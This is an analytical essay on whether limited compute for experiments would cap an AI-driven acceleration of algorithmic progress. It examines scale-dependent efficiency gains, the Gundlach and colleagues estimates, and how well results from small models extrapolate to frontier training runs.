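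The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 4–5× a year for training compute and 3.3× for the world's stock of AI chips, support the premise. If both rates had held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments would have fallen about sevenfold with training compute growing 4× a year, and about sixtyfold with 5× growth. But the chip rate is a recent estimate and may not apply to the whole decade.

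An obvious answer is that laboratories employed many more researchers at the end of the decade than at the beginning. In a production function with complements, extra labour can make up for fewer experiments, up to a point. The table shows the pace of software progress at the end of the decade relative to the beginning, using the formula with ρ = −0.4, the value from Epoch's argument, and equal weights on the two inputs. It makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

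| Near-frontier experiments over the decade | Labour grows 10× | Labour grows 100× |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| Fall by half | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| Fall sevenfold | 0.5× | 0.7× |

Davidson's objection has force only if frontier-sized experiments became much scarcer. The compute-bottleneck view predicts a clear slowdown if their number fell sevenfold, but none if it stayed level or halved. It also matters whose experiments are counted, because Davidson's figure is for the whole world, while a laboratory is limited by its own chips. The leading laboratories may have kept their research compute growing as fast as their training runs by taking a larger share of the world's supply.

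Davidson described the trend less dramatically in a forum comment on the inputs to AI research. He noted that compute had been growing at about 4× a year, but that the size of experiment needed to stay near the frontier had grown by a similar amount. That is close to the first row of the table, where the near-frontier view passes the historical test comfortably.

A slowdown in progress is also hard to rule out. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues assumed a constant yearly rate, so it could not have detected one. Estimates for different periods use different methods and different kinds of model, and their intervals are wide enough to hide a twofold change in the rate. A severe slowdown is unlikely, though, because the more recent estimates are generally higher than the older ones.

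A second answer is that the growth of training runs may have produced some of the progress, because larger runs can make methods worthwhile that gave little benefit at smaller scales. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which improves performance greatly at high training compute and relatively little at low compute. They warn that historical estimates may credit research with some gains that were possible only because compute rose. On this account, the growth in frontier runs made near-frontier experiments scarcer but also gave researchers more to find. Progress could have stayed fast despite the scarcity, but the past would then be a poor guide to a period in which compute stops growing.

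### Growing hardware and fixed hardware

Both sides of this exchange base their arguments on a decade when the frontier run kept growing. A laboratory had to expand its research compute by 4–5× a year to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments. On fixed hardware, if neither the research compute nor the frontier run changes in physical size, *E* stays constant, and the laboratory in the first example can run three frontier-sized experiments every year.

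For the sceptic, the problem is that the number of frontier-sized experiments cannot rise either. If good ideas become harder to find and a laboratory needs more tests, it can buy more chips when hardware is growing. With fixed hardware, it has to take compute from the frontier run or the automated researchers, accept a smaller gain in capability, or learn more from each test. Past experience does not show how much extra labour can speed up progress when hardware is fixed. In the formula with ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour raises progress to 2.4× its starting pace, well short of the ceiling of about 6×. A laboratory could therefore have benefited steadily from hiring throughout the decade and still reach that ceiling soon after automating its research.

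Fixed hardware may also help in a way that the historical comparison misses. One argument for near-frontier experiments is that methods stop working as runs get larger. If this depends on a run's physical size, meaning the number of operations it takes, then frontier runs stay the same size while the hardware is fixed, and findings from last year's experiments still apply to this year's frontier run. Researchers could also spend several generations of models learning how small tests relate to a full run of that size. If it depends instead on the model's capability, last year's small experiments become less informative with every gain in efficiency, even on fixed hardware. The equation for *E* leaves out this distinction because it sets the useful size of an experiment at a fixed fraction of the frontier run's physical compute.

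## The view that efficiency gains themselves need more compute

The third view holds that an efficiency gain varies with the size of the run, whereas the first two treat algorithmic efficiency as a single number that applies equally to a small trial and a frontier run. On this view, many of the largest gains appear in full only at large scale, so they greatly reduce the compute needed for frontier runs but only slightly reduce it for small experiments. If so, past progress depended a good deal on growth in compute and would slow if that growth stopped.

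### A shifted line and a steeper one

A language model's loss is its average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Some of that error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. If researchers subtract that part and plot the rest against training compute on logarithmic axes, the results for any one method fall close to a downward-sloping straight line.

A scale-independent improvement shifts the line to the left without changing its slope. If the new method needs 5 units of compute to match what the old one achieves with 10, it needs 5,000 to match what the old one achieves with 10,000. A scale-dependent improvement usually makes the line steeper. The new method might still need 5 units to match the old one's 10, but only 100 units to match its 10,000. The compute-equivalent gain is then 2 for the small run and 100 for the large one.

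Suppose a laboratory's trials are small and its frontier run is large. Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier has risen a hundredfold, but the laboratory can run only twice as many trials. The pass-through to experiments, η, is then log 2 / log 100, or 0.15. Near-frontier experiments would get almost the full hundredfold gain, but if the laboratory uses that gain to train a more capable frontier model, the cancellation that Whitfill and Wu describe applies, and it can run no more of these experiments than before.

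Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of each type. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and still helps today's models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by making parts of the network share stored results, helps a small model very little and a large one much more, because memory is scarce in large models.

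### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Most of the evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about four hundred times smaller than the full GPT-2, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step to a better place reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser, the rule that decides how to adjust the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments changed it by less than 5%.

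Gundlach and colleagues then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer arrived in 2017. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×. For the refinements that came after the first transformer, the combined gain was 1.33×, against a predicted 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the original car because nothing around it fits, so an engineer who made that swap would overrate the modern engine. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers overstates algorithmic progress for the same reason.

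From published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues attribute less than another factor of ten to innovations they did not test. They therefore put the total gain in small runs below 100×, less than 1/200 of the figure they set out to explain.

To see whether scale could fill the gap, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, and fitted a line to each family. At a loss of 5.3 the transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM, as before. At a loss of 4.4 it needed 29× less. The fitted slopes imply that the transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute, which gives an advantage of about 77× at the scale of 2017's models. When they repeated the test on the post-2017 refinements and on the choice of optimiser, the lines were almost parallel, so those gains barely changed with scale.

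The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. A rule from 2020, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into the model. That rule came from experiments that were too small, and the one that replaced it in 2022, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, increases model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using a published formula for loss, without training new models. By their calculation, the gain is about 1.2× for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× for a run of about 10²² FLOP (the level they use for 2023), and 7× for a run of 10²³ FLOP. The new rule would therefore have saved less than a fifth of the compute in the smallest run and about 86% in the largest. The researchers warn that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

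In total, they account for a gain of 3,360× at 2023 levels of compute. The switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers contributes 352× and the change to the Chinchilla rule contributes 3.7×, which multiply to about 1,300×. Because separate gains multiply, it is natural to compare them by their logarithms, and on that basis these two changes make up 88% of the total. The 3,360× gain falls short of 22,000× by a factor of six or seven.

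Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years, based on a compute-equivalent gain of 7×. But they suspected that 20% was too low if the transformer had made it easier to use more compute productively, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues later argued. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60× to Ho and colleagues, which doesn't match the 7×.)

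### Different versions and a long extrapolation

Some of these numbers changed considerably between versions of the paper, and commentators mostly quote the earlier ones.

| Measure | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Gain over the LSTM at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain at 2023 levels of compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Part due to the two scale-dependent changes | 2,700× | about 1,300× |
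| Share of logarithmic gains | 89% | 88% |

The most quoted number, 21,400×, is the earlier version's extrapolation to 2025, so it isn't comparable with 3,360×. The total for the same year roughly halved between versions. The share has barely changed, so it is safer to rely on.

Every large number in the analysis is extrapolated from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments on eight graphics chips in three days. The run that reached a loss of 5.3 took about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about one second for an H100 at its peak rate. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objected that the earlier version of the analysis was "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and pointed out that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale. He also had the impression, from talking to Gundlach, that the project was short of compute.

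Small errors in slope lead to large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. The transformer's excess loss fell with the 0.093 power of compute and the LSTM's with the 0.067 power. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485× to 35,860×. The two changes would still account for most of the gain. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning of the LSTM at each size might have narrowed the gap.

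Cunningham and colleagues write that the paper shows "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. That word is fair for the existence of the effect, since the advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× within the range the experiments covered, but too strong for the size of the effect at the frontier. Some earlier studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the slope, while one on speech found that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs.

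### Progress without new ideas

If a method's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise steadily without a steady supply of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, each new model looks more efficient than the one before, and the earlier version of the paper put this growth at about 63% a year. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so measured progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary transformer describes what researchers have added.

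This could explain why Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after 2017. Developers had the transformer by then, and the compute for notable models was growing about 4.1× a year, so they gained more from the transformer each year. Ho now thinks estimates of the returns to research effort may be far too high for this reason, and Chan and colleagues share this concern. Ho also thinks his older figure of 3× a year for software progress was too low, and correcting it would raise the same estimates. He isn't sure of the net effect.

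### Evidence from other methods

The third view is also supported by evidence from methods more recent than these two changes, which are now several years old. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, collects this evidence. One of the methods is the mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a scale-independent gain of 2×, a figure they took from the literature. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, which kept growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates can't both be right, because the gain grows with compute but the larger estimate is for the smaller scale. The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges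 that improved ways of scaling these models may be scale-dependent, but leaves the question to future work. If they are, the improvements since 2017 that look independent of scale shrink to little more than the 1.33× from the ablations.

Some gains are larger at small scale. Forethought describes a paper on data filtering, the removal of poor-quality text before training, which found that filtering helps less as compute rises and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. An improvement like this reduces the compute needed for small experiments more than it reduces the compute needed for frontier runs, so on its own it would give a pass-through above 1. But it would save compute on experiments whose recipe the laboratory shouldn't use in its frontier run.

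The evidence is thinnest for reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind recent reasoning models. Forethought considers it rather likely that gains there depend strongly on scale. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Ho similarly argues that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gundlach and colleagues measured how gains in pre-training vary with compute, but nobody has done this for reinforcement learning. It would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages that also affect the result. Forethought adds that the main benefit of reinforcement learning may be on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

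### A rough value for the pass-through

Cunningham and colleagues attribute two yearly rates of pre-training progress to Gundlach and colleagues, 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. If useful experiments stay small while the frontier run moves ahead, the number of experiments grows at the first rate and measured efficiency at the second. The pass-through is then the ratio of their logarithms,

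η = ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44.

A tenfold efficiency gain at the frontier would allow about 2.8 times as many experiments. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.2, it would raise the ceiling on the pace of research from 32× to about 88×, instead of the 320× that Davidson's argument implies.

It is unclear where the two rates come from. The latest version's total of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 works out at 2.1× a year. Over the same 11 years, 1.5× a year compounds to about 86×, close to the upper limit of 100× for small runs, and 2.5× a year compounds to about 24,000×, close to the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues. The two rates may therefore be those totals converted to annual rates. In that case, the ratio compares an upper limit from one study with a statistical estimate from another.

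Other figures from the same research lead to similar conclusions. Forethought uses the earlier version's numbers, in which the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× with growing compute but only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the latest version, multiplying the gains from the ablations by the gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models gives about 16×.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain in small runs | Gain in frontier runs | Ratio of logarithms |
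|---|---|---|---|
| Rates cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5× a year | 2.5× a year | 0.44 |
| Latest version of the Gundlach paper | about 16× | 3,360× | 0.34 |
| Earlier version, as used by Forethought | 155× | 21,400× | 0.51 |

The three rows are not independent, because they all draw on the same small experiments, and they cover only pre-training. Even the 10¹⁸ FLOP in the last row would take one H100 less than twenty minutes. Laboratories can run much larger trials, and a fixed-capability trial closer in size to the frontier run gets more of a scale-dependent gain, so its pass-through would be higher. For experiments that have to grow with the frontier run, the pass-through remains zero whatever the ratio. A value of 0.44 is reasonable for an example but too uncertain to settle a forecast.

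Forethought notes that the 155× gain in small runs comes almost entirely from switching to the transformer. A laboratory can make that switch only once, and without it, efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP would have improved much more slowly than the doubling every 13 months that the 155× implies.

### If compute stopped growing

In the standard model, capability depends on effective compute, or *C* = *A* × *T* with *T* for training compute, so a laboratory on fixed hardware can keep improving for as long as it finds better algorithms. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative,

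*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

In a frontier run of 100 units, raising *A* from 20 to 100 raises capability from 2,000 to 10,000, as in the standard model. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, and capability stays at *T*², or 10,000, until the laboratory gets more chips. If it then doubles its compute, capability quadruples, because the larger run can also use algorithms that the smaller run could not.

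Under the formula, small experiments gain even less from better algorithms. A trial that has to reach a capability of 400 takes 40 units when *A* is 10 and 20 units when *A* is 20. No algorithm can reach 400 with fewer than 20 units. As *A* rises from 20 to 100, the frontier model becomes five times as capable, but the trial still takes 20 units.

This formula shows what the standard model leaves out. Nobody proposes it as a description of real training, and the measured lines for transformers and LSTMs show no such sudden stop. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard model in their own calculations, assuming that capability responds equally to algorithms and compute. They accept that the two responses can differ if progress depends on scale.

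#### Whether scaling shaped the search

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the third view. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling. A developer that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will pay off then, and can test them when the chips arrive. A developer facing a long-term limit on compute would have no incentive to find such methods and no way to test them. It would look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. If it happened in AI research, the past bias towards large scale would be weak evidence about progress on fixed hardware.

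The GPT-2 figures in the same paper give this reply some support. The training time needed to match GPT-2, which is small by current standards, fell about 2.5× a year, the same as the frontier rate and far above the 1.5× a year for small runs. If small-scale progress really was that fast, the pass-through could be close to 1. But the figures measure time, not FLOP, so part of the gain may come from using chips better, and a fixed target is easier to optimise for than the next frontier model.

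Ho doubts that large gains at constant compute are available, since researchers would probably have found them already. The argument from incentives is only a partial reply, because laboratories have always wanted to get more out of the chips they had, even while waiting for new ones. A laboratory whose hardware stopped growing would also still have a very large frontier run, where it would keep using methods that need large scale. It would lose the extra gain that such methods bring each year as runs get larger.

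#### New gains at later levels of compute

Forethought describes scale-dependent progress as a series of pools, each holding the improvements that become worthwhile at a certain level of compute. Growing compute opens new pools, and researchers gradually empty the ones they can reach. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise, because their gains are larger and stand out more clearly against a well-tuned older method. An algorithm that would give a 3× gain today might give 100× if someone discovered it later and used it with more compute.

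This view supports two opposite forecasts. Efficiency at constant compute has doubled about every 13 months, rather than the seven or eight months that most estimates suggest, so future progress at constant compute may also be slow. But past progress becomes a worse guide to the future, because later increases in compute may make more algorithms available than earlier ones did. Forethought suggests that a software intelligence explosion beginning when compute has reached 10³² FLOP might yield many algorithms that were out of reach at 10²⁷ FLOP.

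The second forecast depends on when compute stops growing. It makes an explosion more plausible after another long period of compute growth, but gives no reason to expect one on today's chips, because researchers can't reach the next pool of efficiency gains without larger runs. Forethought's case for larger pools later on, which it calls uncertain, also rests mostly on analogy. It compares human brains with the smaller but similarly structured brains of other primates, and considers the gains from organising 10,000 people well instead of ten.

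The same reasoning applies to legal limits on compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters also favour restricting algorithmic research, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall came from larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. This assumes that the bias towards scale would persist under the cap, which Cunningham and colleagues question.

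Recent experience also counts against a strong form of the third view. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he used to, but thinks that limits on compute do not rule it out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10–40%.

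## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Smaller experiments ease the compute limit only if their results still hold in a frontier run, so much of the disagreement between Davidson and his critics depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, describes this practice as ubiquitous in model development but warns that the results are not always reliable.

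### How researchers extrapolate

To predict a large run, a laboratory carries out a scaling study, in which it fits a curve to the losses of a series, or ladder, of small models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use

*L* = *m* / *T*^*s* + *L*₀,

where *L* is the loss, *T* is the training compute and *L*₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two numbers describe how large the remaining error is (*m*) and how quickly it falls (*s*). Three runs are enough to determine the three unknowns, and the curve then gives a prediction for any larger run. A second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into a score on a benchmark.

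The fit is useful only if every model on the ladder has suitable hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. One of these, the learning rate, controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and its best value depends on the network's width. Each output of a wider layer adds up more terms, so if every parameter moves by the same amount, a layer 4,096 units wide can change its output 64 times as much as a layer 64 units wide. A learning rate that suits the narrow network may therefore make the wide one unstable.

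Researchers have two main ways to carry hyperparameters from small models to large ones. With maximal update parametrisation, they rescale the network according to its width so that the same setting works best at both sizes. Alternatively, they measure how the best setting changes across increasingly large models and extrapolate, as DeepSeek has done. Both methods save a lot of compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run of a model with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, because compute grows with the square of model size when the data grow in proportion. Trying 100 settings on the small model would therefore take about a tenth of the compute of one large run.

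A laboratory can use small tests to filter ideas because it only needs to know how the ideas rank. Suppose it tests a hundred ideas at 1 unit of compute each, the best ten at 10 units each, and the best one at 100 units. That takes 300 units, whereas testing all hundred at full size would take 10,000. The filter works only if the small tests rank the ideas in nearly the same order as full-sized tests would.

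### When the curves cross

In the following invented example, the ranking of two methods changes as compute grows. The table shows each method's loss above *L*₀. The old method's excess loss is inversely proportional to the 0.10 power of compute. The new method starts with a lower loss but improves more slowly, with an exponent of 0.08.

| Training compute (units) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
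| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At 1 unit of compute, the new method looks like a clear improvement, since the old one would need almost 3 units to match it. The two methods perform equally at about 190 units, and beyond that the old one is better. The old method would need only about 180,000 units to match a frontier run that used a million units with the new method, so a laboratory that adopted the new method for that run would waste more than four fifths of its compute.

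A laboratory that ran both methods at 1 and 10 units could see the new method's lead shrinking and predict the crossing, but only with very accurate measurements. If it measured the new method's loss at 10 units as 1.47 instead of 1.50, an error of about 2%, the fitted curves would cross at roughly 6,300 units instead of 190.

Researchers have measured reversals like this one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a model should repeat a limited supply of text. On data derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters, but 24 were clearly better at 80 million. The paper also explains why more small runs may not help. The ranking reverses if the gap between two options changes by more than the small model's margin. Measuring the small model more precisely gives no information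 about that change, and only a run of a different size can reveal it. Dataset rankings can also reverse. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), many datasets that look better at 150 million parameters are worse at a billion, because the loss falls at a different rate on each.

Small tests can also lead a laboratory to reject a method that would have won at large scale, and this mistake is harder to notice. If the old method in the table had been the new one, it would have lost every small test and the laboratory would probably have dropped it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some algorithms hurt performance at small scale but would improve it in larger runs. When a method wins small tests by mistake, the laboratory finds out by running a large test, but nobody runs a large test on a method that lost. Neither mistake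 arises when the curves are parallel, as they are for the refinements to the transformer since 2017, at least over the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Why the Kaplan rule failed

The best-known failure of extrapolation is the 2020 Kaplan rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), the best number of parameters grows with the 0.73 power of compute under Kaplan's rule and the 0.50 power under the Chinchilla rule. If compute grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule calls for 155 times as many parameters and only 6.5 times as much data, whereas the Chinchilla rule calls for about a 32-fold increase in each. Lourie and colleagues report that early language models, including GPT-3, were under-trained as a result of Kaplan's rule.

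Pearce and Song attribute much of the error to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters in small models. The team left out the embedding table, which converts pieces of text into numbers. Suppose a small model has 5 million parameters in this table and 5 million elsewhere. Making the network ten times wider multiplies the table by 10 and the rest by 100, for a total of 550 million parameters. The model has grown 55-fold, but a researcher who ignores the table measures hundredfold growth and overestimates how fast the best model size rises. In large models the table is a small share of the total, so leaving it out distorts the result less.

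*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found further causes by reproducing the experiment with models of similar size. It started from a steeper version of the rule, with an exponent of 0.88. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70. In the reproduction of Kaplan's setup, the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) regardless of the run's length, so it would have taken up about half of a run of 3 billion tokens. Correcting this lowered the exponent to about 0.60, much closer to the Chinchilla value.

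Later researchers therefore corrected the error mostly with small runs, although small runs had also caused it. The details that misled Kaplan's team mattered most in small models, and these researchers knew there was an error to look for. A laboratory extrapolating a new method to the frontier for the first time doesn't have that advantage.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless cite Kaplan's paper, along with the Chinchilla one, as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible. They are partly right, because Kaplan's team showed that a language model's loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute. But the team was wrong about which kind of model to build with that compute. Predicting how well one recipe will do is easier than predicting which of two will do better, because the gap between them may be smaller than the error in either prediction.

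### How well small rankings hold up

Lourie and colleagues think researchers have been too pessimistic about small models. In their experiments, six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law, and hyperparameter tuning mattered most. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random choices of hyperparameters at each size they could see no law, with 64 they got a rough one, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

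Small models need this much search because few of their possible settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A comparison between two poorly tuned small models may therefore show only which one happened to get better settings.

Lourie and colleagues then tested their approach on whether a transformer should apply normalisation before or after each of its main steps, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. Their small runs favoured normalising before each step, which is now standard. When they extrapolated the curves with a separate *L*₀ for each design, normalising after each step overtook it at sizes beyond any they had tested, but with a shared *L*₀ it did not. They chose the standard design because it was easier to tune and did better at sizes close to those tested.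 They already knew the accepted answer, so the study is a weaker test than a prediction about a new method would be. Their fitted laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that, comparisons increasingly depend on *L*₀, which is hard to estimate from small runs.

Magnusson and colleagues measured rankings more directly, by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in a small model also did so at a billion parameters. Rankings at 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The billion-parameter models used about 44 times as much compute. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws across several sizes did no better than ranking models of one size with the same compute.

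Some of the mistaken 20% were probably close comparisons, since repeated runs of the same billion-parameter model could differ by a couple of percentage points. Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models gave good predictions for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost no good predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

A better way of scoring the small models greatly improved predictions on some benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability each small model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This probability can rise long before the model starts getting the answer right. With measures of this kind, they could predict more than 80% of the pairs on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the compute of the large runs.

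*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result for blends of training data. A simple formula that adds up the effect of each ingredient, fitted to small runs, recovered most of the ranking of blends in models of 1 million, 60 million and 1 billion parameters. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) addresses a larger jump in model size, for example from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It looks for the measurement on a small model that best predicts reasoning ability in a large one.

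These studies are the best evidence that results from small experiments transfer to large ones, but even the largest runs in *DataDecide* used only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Magnusson and colleagues point out that large runs are expensive, which makes small tests attractive but also makes it expensive to check whether those tests led to the right decision.

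### What small models cannot show

The people who train the largest models do run tests at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. Published notes on an OpenAI talk about the model, titled *GPT 4.5*, quote a speaker who mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning tests that look for problems before the main run. The speakers also describe test loss as predictable, so the team seems to have trusted its scaling laws and still run large tests. Some of those tests may have been about engineering, since GPT-4.5 was too big for one cluster of chips, but they would use experiment compute either way.

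Reinforcement learning on reasoning poses a different problem, because it can reinforce only successes and a small model may almost never succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.06%, so a good training method and a bad one would both score close to zero. Researchers could give the small model easier problems, but they would then have to show that the method that works best on easy problems also works best on hard ones. *Signal and Noise* similarly reports that on some benchmarks, only models with large compute budgets do better than chance.

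### What researchers told Forethought

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times faster than a person. One question was how much it would help if the copies worked out when a smaller experiment would do and extrapolated from it.

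| Researcher | Gain from running smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | More than fixing all bugs (itself 1.5× to 2×) | About 3× |
| 3 | 10× | 20× |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | About 3× to 10× |
| 5 | 15–20% | 3× to 10× |

The overall figures come from the five researchers' guesses about how long several years of normal progress would take. The range in the middle column is too wide to support a forecast. Forethought found the five through its own professional networks and says they probably represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also let compute grow, so the answers do not apply directly to fixed hardware.

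The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. They said that small experiments are already standard practice and are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, a limit that abundant AI labour would remove. Large experiments would gain less. One researcher warned that running many small experiments has limited value if the results don't carry over to larger models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The researcher thought that finding the smallest experiment that still gives most of the information could partly solve the problem.

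### Getting better at extrapolating

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the compute limit does not change if *x*, the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs, stays constant, for example because AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. If *x* rises, so does the limit. In Davidson's formula with ρ = −0.4, the pace of research cannot exceed 5.7× today's. If better extrapolation made *x* ten times larger, the limit would rise to 57×. Researcher 1's guess of a 5% saving in experiment time would raise it only to about 5.9×, assuming the saving allows 5% more experiments. A single improvement raises the limit only once, so *x* would have to grow along with the software to keep raising it. If *x* tripled every time algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold, the pass-through η would be about 0.48 instead of zero.

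*DataDecide* gives a small example of a rising *x*, since its improved scoring got better predictions from the same runs. Automated researchers might find many more improvements of that kind, and they could also use a better hyperparameter search than the random sampling that Lourie and colleagues used. Chan and colleagues think it plausible that further research would produce better extrapolation.

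Tuning uses up part of the compute that small experiments save. If a test a thousandth of the size of a full run needs 256 attempts to be reliable, the effective *x* is about 4. By their own compute ratios, Lourie and colleagues' normalisation study used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model, whereas running each design once at that size would have taken two. Small tests save a lot only when the target model is much larger. At 10 billion parameters, where a run takes a hundred times as much compute, their study would use about a fortieth of the compute of a direct comparison, but they would have to extrapolate to a model about 75 times bigger than any they had trained.

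The value of *x* also differs between questions, and the questions with a low *x* use most of the compute. Suppose a laboratory can settle 90% of its questions with runs a thousandth of full size, but the other 10%, perhaps in reinforcement learning, need full-sized runs. Its average *x* is then just under 10. Making the small runs ten times smaller would raise that average by less than 1%, while finding equally small tests for half of the questions that now need full-sized runs would almost double it.

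## Faster use of chips and better learning per operation

The number of experiments that a laboratory can run depends partly on how small they can be and partly on how long each one occupies the chips. For any training run,

chip-hours = operations needed / useful operations per chip-hour.

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would take 1,000 chip-hours at the peak rate. Chips seldom reach that rate, and at 40% of it the run takes 2,500 chip-hours. A laboratory can halve the chip-hours by raising hardware utilisation, the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves, from 40% to 80%. It can also halve them by improving learning efficiency, using a training method that achieves the same learning with half the operations. The two gains multiply, so doing both cuts the run to 625 chip-hours.

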